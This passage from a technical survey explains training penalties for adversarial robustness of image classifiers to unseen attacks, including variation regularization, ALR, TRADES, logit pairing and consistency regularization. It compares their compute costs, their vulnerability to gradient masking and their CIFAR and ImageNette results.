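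Later measurements also show partial conflict between robustness to different attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) examined 21 attacks on CIFAR-10, starting from a network already robust to ℓ∞ changes. Training on ℓp attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which change an image's content or appearance, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to ℓp attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models and found that worst-case accuracy across several norms averaged 23.5 percentage points below accuracy under ℓ∞ alone. Training on several norms recovers some of the loss. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) achieved union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

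A model that resists the union of two attacks may still fail when an attacker mixes them. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker use part of the perturbation budget on a rotation or translation and the rest on ℓ∞ noise. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 65.7% under the union to 56.0%. When they mixed ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise, accuracy fell only from 61.1% to 58.0%, which fits their proof that such mixtures are no stronger than the union when the classifier is linear near the data. Corollary 3.2 covers only the union, because a rotated image with added noise may belong to neither threat model, so its logits can lie farther from the clean ones than either sensitivity allows.

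## Adding the variation penalty to adversarial training

A trainer who doesn't know the target attack can still measure source variation and try to reduce it. In 2022, Dai and colleagues did this by adding source variation to the adversarial training loss, a method they named adversarial training with variation regularization (AT-VR).

### The objective

AT-VR looks for the model $f=g\circ h$ that minimizes

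$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\ell(f(x'),y_i)\;+\;\lambda\max_{u,v\in S(x_i)}\|h(u)-h(v)\|_2\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary adversarial loss. The second is λ times the largest distance between the features of two allowed versions of the image. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary adversarial training. The two maxima usually involve three different attacked images, because the version with the highest loss need not be one of the two whose features are farthest apart.

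The adversarial loss depends only on the worst version of each image, while the penalty also counts movement that makes the model more confident in the right answer. In the earlier two-class example, the source attack could move $t$ anywhere between 1.0 and 2.0. The loss depends on the lower end of that range, and the penalty depends on its whole width. Suppose training could change this model only by multiplying its logits by some factor $c\ge0$. It would then minimize

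$$\ln(1+e^{-2c})+\sqrt2\,\lambda c.$$

The best $c$ for this image is 1.29 when λ is 0.1, 0.30 when λ is 0.5, and zero when λ is 1, which gives both classes equal probability. In real training, all images share the same weights, and larger logits are better for images with larger margins, but each image still involves this trade-off.

Minimizing the theoretical bound would require a larger λ than anyone is likely to want. With an expansion function of slope $k$, the bound on target loss is the source loss plus $\sqrt2\,k$ times the source variation, so λ would be $\sqrt2\,k$. Since $k$ is at least 1, λ would be at least 1.41, and for the change from ℓ2 to ℓ∞, where the measured slope is about 16, it would be about 23. Dai and colleagues used values between 0.1 and 1 in their main experiments. Because the bound is loose, λ is better chosen by experiment than by minimizing the bound.

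### Searching for the farthest pair

Like the highest loss, the largest feature distance has no formula for a neural network. Dai and colleagues search for it with a version of PGD that moves two points at once. For an ℓp ball of radius ε around an image $x$, the steps are:

1. Add uniform random noise between −ε and ε to every pixel value of $x$, and project the result onto the ball. Do this twice, with different noise, to get $u$ and $v$.
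2. Compute the distance between the features, $\|h(u)-h(v)\|_2$.
3. Compute the gradient of this distance with respect to each point, and move each point one step of size α in the direction that increases the distance.
4. Project both points back onto the ball.
5. After $n$ rounds of steps 2 to 4, compute the distance once more and return it as the image's variation.

The trainer multiplies the result by λ, adds it to the adversarial loss and updates the weights. The update holds $u$ and $v$ fixed and brings their features closer together.

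The two points need different random starts, because if both began at the clean image, their features would be identical and the distance between those features would have no useful gradient. For an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 around a CIFAR image, the noise has an ℓ2 norm of about 16, so projection puts both points on the surface of the ball. Two random directions in so many dimensions are almost at right angles, so the points start about 0.71 apart, out of a maximum of 1.0. For an ℓ∞ ball, the noise is already inside the ball before projection.

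The search needs no label because it compares the model's features for two versions of the same image. In principle, a trainer could compute the penalty on unlabelled images too. Only the adversarial loss uses the label, and this loss also keeps the model from becoming constant.

For the main experiments, Dai and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. The attack and the variation search both took ten steps, of size 2/255 for the ℓ∞ source and 0.075 for the ℓ2 source. They reported results for the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on the test set. This makes the accuracies slightly optimistic, but they did the same for ordinary adversarial training, so the comparison is fair.

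### Logits or earlier features

The penalty can apply to any layer. Dai and colleagues mainly apply it to the logits, and in an appendix to the features that enter the final fully connected layers. Because λ multiplies a distance, its useful size depends on the scale of the chosen layer's outputs. If the layers after the features have Lipschitz constant σ, the logits move at most σ times as far as the features. A feature penalty of strength λσ is therefore at least as large as a logit penalty of strength λ.

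The table compares the strongest penalties tried at each layer for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Union accuracy here covers the source attack, ℓ∞ changes of 12/255, ℓ2 changes of 1, StAdv and Recolor.

| Source | Layer | λ | Clean accuracy | Source accuracy | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | Logits | 1 | 85.21% | 67.38% | 11.77% |
| ℓ2 | Features | 5 | 84.75% | 66.93% | 10.83% |
| ℓ∞ | Logits | 0.5 | 72.91% | 48.84% | 12.59% |
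| ℓ∞ | Features | 2 | 75.58% | 48.35% | 11.44% |

The results are similar when λ is four or five times larger for features than for logits. That ratio doesn't hold for VGG-16, an older network design, where the largest reported feature penalty was 0.05, a third of the largest logit penalty.

A later comparison favours the logits more clearly. In 2025, Dai and colleagues trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 changes with ALR, which penalizes sensitivity instead of variation. With λ = 1 on the logits, clean accuracy was 89.43% and union accuracy over four attacks was 31.27%. With λ = 5 on the features, they were 83.7% and 20.16%. After the team fine-tuned both versions on three more attacks, the feature version had slightly higher union accuracy (37.15% against 34.92%) but still lower clean accuracy.

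Feature penalties also have a theoretical weakness. A network can divide its features by ten and multiply the weights of a linear last layer by ten. The logits and adversarial loss stay the same, but the penalty falls to a tenth. The bound on the threat-model gap doesn't improve, because σ rises tenfold. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, discourages this rescaling to some extent. With a logit penalty, the network can't shrink the penalized distances without changing the loss.

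### Perceptual, warping and colour attacks

The algorithm above requires a projection, which is easy for an ℓp ball but not for some other sources, such as the LPIPS attack used in perceptual adversarial training (PAT). In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) proposed training against every change that people can't see, and used LPIPS distance to approximate that set. LPIPS normalizes the activations of a network's layers, joins them into one long vector $\phi(x)$ and measures $d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$. The network can be the classifier being trained or a separate, fixed one. In one study, LPIPS based on AlexNet, an early image network, had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed an attack's changes.

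The boundary of an LPIPS ball depends on a neural network, so projecting onto it is slow. For training, Laidlaw and colleagues used a faster attack, Fast-LPA, that subtracts a cost from the loss whenever the image leaves the ball. To combine variation regularization with PAT (PAT-VR), Dai and colleagues replaced the loss in this attack with a feature distance. Their search maximizes

$$\|h(u)-h(v)\|_2-\tau\big[\max(0,\,d(u,x)-\varepsilon)+\max(0,\,d(v,x)-\varepsilon)\big].$$

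Both points start at the clean image plus a little Gaussian noise. During the search, the weight τ grows exponentially to 10, which increases the penalty for leaving the ball, while the step size, measured in LPIPS distance, shrinks to ε/10. Before each step, the algorithm makes a small trial move along the gradient, measures its LPIPS distance, and scales the real step accordingly.

Neither Fast-LPA nor this variation search projects its final points onto the ball, so these points may lie slightly outside it. Laidlaw and colleagues consider this acceptable for training but not for evaluation. In PAT-VR, the search can therefore overestimate variation. Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with PAT-VR for 100 epochs, using AlexNet to compute the LPIPS distance, with bounds of 0.5 and 1 and λ of 0.05 or 0.1.

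StAdv describes a warp by a flow field, which gives each pixel a displacement. The original attack looks for one field that causes a wrong answer without distorting the image much. To measure variation, Dai and colleagues search for two fields, $f_1$ and $f_2$, that maximize

$$\|h(f_1(x))-h(f_2(x))\|_2-\tau\big(\ell_{\text{flow}}(f_1)+\ell_{\text{flow}}(f_2)\big),$$

where $\ell_{\text{flow}}$ measures the distortion and τ is now a fixed weight. For Recolor, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are two colour maps, and an extra clipping step keeps each colour's change within the allowed bound. The networks trained on these sources used ten search steps, with bounds of 0.03 for StAdv and 0.04 for Recolor, and later faced the usual bounds of 0.05 and 0.06.

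The same idea works for any attack that uses gradients. In their 2025 experiments, Dai and colleagues kept each attack's own search procedure and replaced the classification loss with the distance between the attacked and clean logits. This let them apply ALR to attacks such as Snow and Kaleidoscope without designing a new algorithm for each.

### Computing cost

AT-VR can take three times as long as ordinary adversarial training. We can see why by counting passes. One pass means running an image forward through the network and computing gradients backward.

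| Method | Attack | Variation search | Weight update | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT, 10 steps | 10 | – | 1 | 11 |
| AT-VR, 10 steps for both searches | 10 | 20 | 3 | 33 |
| AT-VR, 10-step attack and 1-step variation search | 10 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| AT-VR, 1 step for both searches | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The variation search takes twice as much computation as the attack because it moves two points. The weight update then uses three images: the adversarial example and the two members of the pair. Training without attacks takes one pass per image, so full AT-VR takes about 33 times as much computation.

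The 2025 experiments used a ten-step attack with a one-step penalty. By the same count, ALR needs 14 passes, or 27% more than adversarial training alone, because its search moves only one point. The measured increase in training time on CIFAR-10 was larger. ALR raised it from 8.35 to 11.15 hours (34%) for an ℓ2 source and from 7.52 to 11.12 hours (48%) for an ℓ∞ source. Elsewhere, the same paper lists the ℓ2 times as 17.17 hours with ALR and 8.68 without, although the accuracies are identical in both places. The paper also scales some training times to the epoch with the best result, so they are a rough measure of time per epoch.

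### One-step training

Dai and colleagues also tested whether one step was enough for each search. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 source of radius 0.5 and evaluated it on the same five-way union.

| Method | Search steps | Clean accuracy | Source accuracy | StAdv accuracy | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 1 | 89.00% | 66.53% | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| AT | 3 | 88.72% | 67.58% | 0.55% | 0.18% |
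| AT | 10 | 88.49% | 66.65% | 0.76% | 0.33% |
| AT-VR, λ = 1 | 1 | 86.88% | 67.00% | 38.34% | 10.09% |
| AT-VR, λ = 1 | 10 | 85.21% | 67.38% | 34.40% | 11.77% |

One-step AT-VR reached a union accuracy of 10.09%, compared with 0.33% for ordinary ten-step adversarial training, and used roughly half the compute, measured by the number of passes. It kept most of the full method's gain in union accuracy and lost less clean accuracy. Extra attack steps hardly changed union accuracy in ordinary adversarial training.

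Dai and colleagues report that this single-step shortcut did not work well with an ℓ∞ source. They attribute this to the attack in the loss term, which becomes the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) when it uses only one step. FGSM computes the gradient once and changes every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed how sensitive FGSM training is to its settings. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 and tested them with a strong PGD attack:

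- Starting FGSM at the clean image gave 0.00% accuracy.
- Starting at a random point in the ball gave 44.01%.
- Keeping the random start and lengthening the step from 8/255 to 10/255 gave 46.06%.
- Lengthening it further, to 16/255, gave 0.00% again.

Seven-step PGD training reached 50.69% but took more than five times as long. Wong and colleagues named the collapse to zero "catastrophic overfitting". *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes it as overfitting to the weaker attack used in training rather than to the training images. In one of its runs, accuracy suddenly rose under FGSM and fell under ten-step PGD around epoch 13.

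According to *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), a random start or stronger initial noise prevents the collapse at moderate radii, but stronger attacks still require an explicit penalty, often one that keeps the network close to linear around each image. Long training may also increase the risk. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), FGSM training collapsed around epoch 30 and a faster variant around epoch 180, both within the 200 epochs that Dai and colleagues used.

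The 2025 results support the view that the attack, not the penalty, was at fault. With a ten-step ℓ∞ attack in the loss and a one-step variation penalty of strength 0.2, a larger network's union accuracy over twelve attacks rose from 1.31% to 5.08%, and source accuracy rose slightly, from 50.98% to 51.53%. For ℓ∞ sources, then, a trainer can use fewer steps for the variation search but not for the attack.

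### When the search misses movement

A search inside the ball can find only a lower bound on variation, so a weak search makes the penalty too small. For a linear feature $h(x)=w\cdot x$ and an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, ten steps of size 0.075 find about 89% of the variation, one step of that size finds 15%, and one step of size 0.5 finds 71%. For a linear feature that depends on many pixels and an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, ten steps of size 2/255 find all of the variation, one step of that size finds 23%, and one step of size 8/255 finds 75%.

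The fraction of the true variation that the search finds depends on the weights, which change during training. If the fraction were the same for every network, a trainer could compensate by raising λ. Training lowers the distance that the search finds, which can happen because the features become more stable or because the network changes so that the gradients no longer lead to the farthest pair. In the second case, the penalty falls while the true variation stays high.

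Something similar happens during catastrophic overfitting. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* measured the gap between a network's outputs on one-step and multi-step attacks, and found that it grew rapidly once the overfitting began. The outputs could still change greatly, but the one-step attack no longer found the images that changed them. The attacks in that experiment searched for high loss, but a search for distant features could in principle fail in the same way.

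Even ten attack steps can be too few for training. Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 against ten-step Recolor without a penalty, and it classified 86.62% of images correctly under that attack but only 39.11% under a 100-step version with the same bound. A network trained against the same attack with a variation penalty of λ = 1 classified 72.92% correctly under the 100-step version. The penalty may therefore reduce overfitting to a weak attack, even though its own search also takes only ten steps. One possible reason is that the search starts from two new random points each time and the penalty applies to movement in any direction, so training is less likely to miss a vulnerability.

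For ℓp sources, some evidence suggests that the penalty doesn't simply hide gradients. When Dai and colleagues ran the full AutoAttack on their penalized ℓ2 network, accuracy was 68.00% after the first attack and 67.38% after all four. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, found no further errors. However, this test only measures accuracy, and a network's features can move farther than the search finds without changing its answers. To check variation, a trainer would need a longer search with several random restarts, since repeating the search used in training could miss the same movement.

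## Other penalties on how much outputs move

Variation regularization (VR) is one of several training penalties that push a network's outputs for two versions of the same image closer together. These penalties differ in which two versions they compare, how the trainer picks them, and what distance they use. They also differ in the rest of the loss, since some accompany adversarial training and others replace it. In the table, "clean loss" means the ordinary classification loss on unaltered images.

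| Penalty | Versions compared | How the trainer picks them | Distance | Rest of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VR (2022) | Two perturbed images | Search for the largest distance | Euclidean, between logits or features | Adversarial |
| ALR (2025) | Clean and perturbed | Search for the largest distance | Euclidean, between logits | Adversarial |
| Noise penalties (2025) | Clean and noisy | At random | Euclidean, between logits | Adversarial |
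| TRADES (2019) | Clean and perturbed | Search for the largest divergence | Divergence between predicted probabilities | Clean |
| Adversarial logit pairing (2018) | Clean and perturbed | Search for a classification error | ℓ2, between logits | Clean and adversarial |
| Manifold regularization (2020) | Two opposite perturbations | At random | Squared Euclidean, plus a term for hidden units | Clean |
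| Consistency regularization (2021) | Two augmented copies, both attacked | Search for the highest classification loss | Divergence between predicted probabilities | Adversarial |

### Measuring from the clean image

In 2025, Dai and colleagues proposed adversarial ℓ2 regularization (ALR), which adds source sensitivity to the adversarial loss in place of variation. For each image, the penalty is

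$$\lambda\max_{u\in S(x)}\|h(u)-h(x)\|_2,$$

where $h$ gives the logits. One end of the distance stays at the clean image, so the search moves only one point.

Sensitivity and variation are never more than a factor of two apart:

$$\mathcal{R}(h,S)\ \le\ \mathcal{V}(h,S)\ \le\ 2\,\mathcal{R}(h,S).$$

To prove this, take a single image $x$. Let $R$ be the largest distance between its clean logits and those of any allowed version, and let $D$ be the largest distance between the logits of any two allowed versions.

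- As before, $R\le D$ because the clean image is itself an allowed version.
- For any two allowed versions $u$ and $v$, the triangle inequality gives $\|h(u)-h(v)\|_2\le\|h(u)-h(x)\|_2+\|h(x)-h(v)\|_2\le 2R$. Hence $D\le 2R$.

Averaging over images gives the result.

Variation is exactly twice sensitivity when, for almost every image, two allowed changes move the logits the full distance $R$ in opposite directions. A linear network meets this condition for an ℓp ball, because reversing the change to the image reverses the movement of the logits. In the earlier two-class example, where the source attack moves $t$ by up to 0.5 in either direction, sensitivity is 0.71 and variation is 1.41.

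The two are equal when no two attacked versions are farther apart than $R$. If the attacker in the example could lower $t$ but never raise it, both would be 0.71. Many cases lie in between. For example, if an attack can push the logits a distance $R$ in several mutually perpendicular directions, and no farther in any other direction, the farthest pair can be $\sqrt2R$ apart.

The inequality also helps compare penalty strengths. In their main comparison on unseen attacks, Dai and colleagues used λ = 0.2 for VR and λ = 0.5 for ALR. Since sensitivity is at least half of variation, the ALR term was at least 0.25 times the variation, compared with 0.2 times for the VR term. ALR was therefore the stronger penalty for any network, provided both searches find the true maximum.

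### Random noise instead of a search

Dai and colleagues also tried penalties that don't require the search. They added random noise to an image and penalized the Euclidean distance between the logits for the noisy and clean images. The noise in each pixel value was either uniform between −σ and σ, with σ = 2 in the main experiments, or Gaussian with standard deviation σ = 0.2.

This noise is very large for pixel values that run from 0 to 1. On a CIFAR image, the typical ℓ2 length before any clipping is 64 for the uniform noise and about 11 for the Gaussian noise. The source attack allows an ℓ2 length of 0.5 for ℓ2 changes and at most 1.74 for ℓ∞ changes. With noise this large, the penalties measure how much outputs change at inputs far outside the source threat model, although Dai and colleagues describe them as approximations to ALR.

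Small noise would hardly move the logits. Random directions among 3,072 pixel values are almost at right angles to each other, so a random change of a given ℓ2 length moves a linear feature, on average, only about 1.4% as far as the worst change of that length.

Heavier noise would solve this problem for a linear network, but real networks are far from linear over such distances, so their average response to heavy noise may be a poor guide to the worst small change. In the linear case $h(x)=Wx+b$, Gaussian noise moves the logits a root-mean-square distance of $\sigma\|W\|_F$, where $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared singular values of $W$. With ten classes there are at most ten singular values, so $\|W\|_F$ is between 1 and 3.2 times the largest, which also determines ALR for an ℓ2 ball. Reducing the average movement under noise would therefore limit the worst movement too.

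When Dai and colleagues used the noise penalties in initial training, robustness to unseen attacks improved, as it did with ALR, but the two differed in fine-tuning. They took ImageNette models adversarially trained on one attack without a penalty and fine-tuned them to resist a new attack as well, for 144 pairs of attacks. Adding ALR during fine-tuning raised union accuracy over the two attacks for most pairs, including by 8.66 percentage points for StAdv followed by Kaleidoscope. Adding uniform noise lowered it for many pairs. Dai and colleagues suggest that noise penalties generally sacrifice some robustness to the attacks used in training.

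The noise penalty also saves little computation. By the earlier count, adversarial training with this penalty takes 13 passes per image, compared with 14 for one-step ALR.

### TRADES

Researchers had penalized the change from clean to attacked outputs well before 2025. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided a model's error under attack into two parts. One is the share of images that it gets wrong without any attack. The other is the share that it gets right but that lie within the attacker's reach of a decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

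$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{x'\in S(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big].$$

Here $p(x)$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_k p_k(x)\ln\big(p_k(x)/p_k(x')\big)$, measures how much the attack changes them. The search starts from the clean image plus a tiny amount of Gaussian noise, because the divergence has zero gradient at the clean image. Like the variation penalty, this one doesn't need labels.

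TRADES has no adversarial classification loss, so all of its robustness comes from the penalty. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 5 raised accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which the most robust classifier is a constant. The data lie on a line and the correct label alternates from one short interval to the next, so the attacker can move any point to one with the other label. A classifier that follows the labels has no clean error but 100% error under attack, while one that always gives the same answer has 50% error in both cases. As β grows, TRADES tends to the constant classifier.

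Unlike the Euclidean distance between logits, the KL divergence depends on the model's confidence. In the two-class example, the source attack can move $t$ from 1.5 to 1.0, which gives a divergence of 0.031. If $t$ starts at 5 instead, the same attack gives a divergence of only 0.00003, while the distance between the logits is 0.71 in both cases. The divergence is at most a quarter of the squared distance between the logits, so an image with low sensitivity also has a low TRADES penalty, but a confident model can have a low penalty on an image with high sensitivity.

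Ignoring this movement is reasonable for the source attack, because the classification loss is nearly flat there too. It may be a disadvantage against an unknown and stronger attack, because logits that change quickly within the source threat model may change much more outside it, and the divergence stays small until the prediction is already uncertain. TRADES therefore doesn't control the quantity in the variation bound, although this argument alone doesn't show that it works worse on unseen attacks.

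### Adversarial logit pairing and its re-evaluation

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, penalized the ℓ2 distance between the logits of a clean image and those of an adversarial example. They searched for an example that causes a classification error rather than one that maximizes the logit distance, so the penalty can miss allowed versions of the image whose logits lie farther from those of the clean image.

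Kannan and colleagues reported that logit pairing raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet images from 3.9%, with adversarial training alone, to 27.9%. They trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images and tested with ℓ∞ changes of up to 16/255, chosen in at most ten attack steps to produce a particular wrong class.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20, the default in the released evaluation code, to 100 reduced accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model predicted the attacker's chosen wrong class for 98.6% of images. When any wrong answer counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%. The loss around the images was often bumpier than for an ordinary network, so gradient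 attacks needed more steps, but they still succeeded.

Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but told Engstrom's team that the published figures came from different, unreleased models. The released model also wasn't trained with the method they mainly recommended, because its classification loss used only clean images. The re-evaluation therefore doesn't directly refute the 27.9% figure, but it shows that a network trained with this penalty can look robust to a short attack and have almost no robustness to a longer one.

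Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own models and tested more versions of the idea. Two of these came from the original paper and use no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing brings together the logits of two randomly chosen images, usually from different classes, and logit squeezing penalizes the length of the logit vector. Neither compares two versions of the same image, and either penalty can fall simply because the logits shrink. They nevertheless appeared to work on handwritten digits until Mosbach and colleagues strengthened the attack:

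| Penalty, on handwritten digits | Default PGD, 40 steps | Larger steps, 200 of them | The same with 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |

Adversarial logit pairing did better than these two versions. On CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 16/255, it raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 7.3% to 10.5% when half the training images were clean and half were attacked. When all the training images were attacked, the penalty made almost no difference (6.4% with it and 6.7% without). Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so differences of a few tenths of a point aren't meaningful. The accuracy of a released model for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Mosbach and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining gains were real robustness or came from a distorted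 loss surface that even their strongest attack had not overcome.

Any penalty that relies on a gradient search, including variation, can fall because the search has stopped working. This is called gradient masking. Accuracy under a similar attack then rises too, so testing with the training attack can't reveal the problem.

TRADES can fail in this way too. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained the same network on CIFAR-100 with the same settings but different random seeds. One run had 24.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, an ordinary difference. Another had 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced that run's accuracy to 12.2% by itself.

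Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. Instability was more common when the penalty weight β was smaller. At β = 1, all ten runs were unstable for every batch size they tried. At β = 3, seven of ten were unstable with batches of 256 images and none with batches of 512. At β = 6, one of ten was unstable with batches of 128 and none with larger batches. When one run became unstable, its accuracy on attacked training images briefly exceeded its accuracy on clean ones, which suggests that the network had adapted to the training attack. Some runs later recovered without intervention.

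A fair test of a logit penalty therefore needs longer attacks than those used in training, several step sizes and random restarts, an attack without gradients, and more than one training run. By this standard, the evidence for ALR is uneven. Dai and colleagues used the full AutoAttack for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes in their main results, but their comparisons between penalties used only two of its attacks, both of which rely on gradients. For StAdv and Recolor, they used 20 search steps. Regularization shows some of its largest gains against StAdv and Recolor, so a longer search and a gradient-free attack would be especially useful for these two. Their results show no sign of gradient masking, but the StAdv and Recolor tests are too weak to exclude it.

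### Opposite random perturbations

In *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, Jin and Rinard (2020) tried to obtain robustness without adversarial examples. They started from manifold regularization, an older technique that assumes the data lie near a smooth, low-dimensional surface and penalizes functions that change quickly along it. Training images are too sparse in pixel space to trace such a surface, so they created extra points close to each image.

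For each image, they draw a perturbation ρ that changes every pixel value by +ε or −ε at random. They penalize $\|f(x+\rho)-f(x-\rho)\|_2^2$, the squared distance between the logits at two opposite corners of the ℓ∞ ball. As in VR, both points are perturbed, but here they are not chosen to make the distance large. By the same reasoning as for small noise, a random pair of corners typically moves a feature spread evenly over all the pixels only about 1.4% as far as the worst pair.

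Jin and Rinard's second penalty acts on the hidden units. A ReLU unit is either off, with output zero, or on, and the pattern of on and off units determines which linear function the network applies to an image. The penalty measures how much the patterns at the two corners differ, using a smooth approximation that has useful gradients. If the pattern were the same throughout the ball, the network would be linear there, and the gap between average and worst movement would be much easier to control.

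This second penalty appears to be essential. On CIFAR-10, a network with both penalties reached 40.5% accuracy under PGD with ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, and 70.0% on clean images. With the logit penalty alone, accuracy was 20.1% under PGD and 34.7% on clean images. With the hidden-unit penalty alone, it was 24.9% under PGD and 90.2% on clean images. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an older penalty that compared clean images with copies containing Gaussian noise gave 94.6% clean accuracy but only 0.15% under attack.

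Gradient masking explains little of the result. An extended version of AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, only reduced accuracy from 40.5% to 36.9%. Jin and Rinard also trained a much smaller network, which had only 36.7% clean accuracy. They used an exact verification tool to prove that 21.0% of its answers were correct throughout the ball, so no stronger attack can lower that figure.

The gain on other attacks is less clear. The larger network had 57.5% accuracy against ℓ2 changes of size 0.5, and Jin and Rinard compared this with a published figure of less than 5% for adversarial training on ℓ∞ changes. That baseline looks far too low. In 2025, Dai and colleagues measured 59.4% against ℓ2 changes of the same size after ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training, though with a larger network.

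Jin and Rinard also tested a Wasserstein attack, which moves brightness between pixels, with limits on how much can move and how far. Their network was 66.0% accurate under this attack, compared with 61% for a network certified against small ℓ∞ changes and 76% for one trained directly on the Wasserstein attack. Most of the five-point advantage over the certified network comes from higher clean accuracy, since the attack lowered their network's accuracy by 3.9 points and the certified network's by about 5.3. The clearest benefit is faster training, which took three hours on one graphics processor, compared with a published figure of 80 hours for standard PGD training.

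### Consistency across augmented images

Data augmentation, which randomly crops, flips or recolours an image, is another way to create two versions of it. In *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021) make two augmented copies of each training image and attack each one separately. They penalize the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on the KL divergence, between the model's predicted probabilities for the two attacked copies. They also compute the adversarial classification loss on both copies.

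The penalty improved robustness only when the copies were attacked before being compared. With the same augmentations and no penalty, accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 was 55.2%. Matching the predictions for the attacked copies raised it to 56.4%, while matching them for the unattacked copies lowered it to 53.1%.

Tack and colleagues used ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes to test networks trained only on ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a different method, perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training.

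| Training | ℓ∞, 8/255 (seen) | ℓ2, 150/255 | ℓ2, 300/255 | ℓ1, 2000/255 | ℓ1, 4000/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 44.9% | 52.6% | 25.7% | 46.0% | 36.9% |
| TRADES | 50.8% | 56.1% | 28.9% | 44.1% | 29.6% |
| AT with AWP | 55.4% | 61.4% | 36.1% | 56.3% | 48.4% |
| AT with consistency | 56.4% | 65.8% | 36.9% | 58.7% | 50.8% |
| TRADES with consistency | 54.9% | 63.7% | 39.2% | 56.5% | 48.3% |

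TRADES did better than adversarial training on the unseen ℓ2 attacks but worse on the ℓ1 attacks, so its penalty doesn't reliably help against attacks in a new norm. Consistency regularization improved every result, by about 14 points for adversarial training on the larger ℓ1 attack.

Most of that gain probably comes from stronger data augmentation rather than the consistency penalty. The AT and TRADES baselines used only random crops and flips, whereas the consistency runs used AutoAugment, a much more varied set of image changes. On the seen attack, these augmentations alone raised accuracy from 44.9% to 55.2%, and the penalty added only 1.2 points. Tack and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for the unseen attacks.

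They also tested the networks at the end of training, after the baselines had begun to overfit. The best checkpoint from ordinary adversarial training had 52.7% accuracy on the seen attack, nearly eight points more than the final one. AWP, which also reduces overfitting but doesn't compare augmented copies, came within 2.4 points of the consistency method on both ℓ1 attacks. These results are stronger evidence for reducing overfitting than for matching predictions as a defence against unseen ℓp attacks. The experiments don't cover adversarial warping or recolouring.

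## Measured robustness to unseen attacks

The theory does not establish how closely source and target variation are linked, so experiments are needed to test whether the penalties help against new attacks. In 2022, Dai and colleagues trained networks with and without variation regularization (VR) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette. The source attack was either ℓ2 changes of size 0.5 or ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. They tested each network on ℓ∞ changes of 12/255, ℓ2 changes of size 1, StAdv and Recolor. In each test the attacker could also use the source attack, so the target always contained the source. Union accuracy covers the source and all four targets.

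### Union accuracy with and without the penalty

| Images and network | Source | λ | StAdv accuracy, without and with VR | Union accuracy, without and with VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 1 | 0.76% → 34.40% | 0.33% → 11.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 4.38% → 18.62% | 2.48% → 12.59% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | ℓ∞ | 0.7 | 2.28% → 25.33% | 1.10% → 14.72% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 7.31% → 10.57% | 4.35% → 6.83% |
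| ImageNette, ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 1 | 1.27% → 18.04% | 0.00% → 6.80% |
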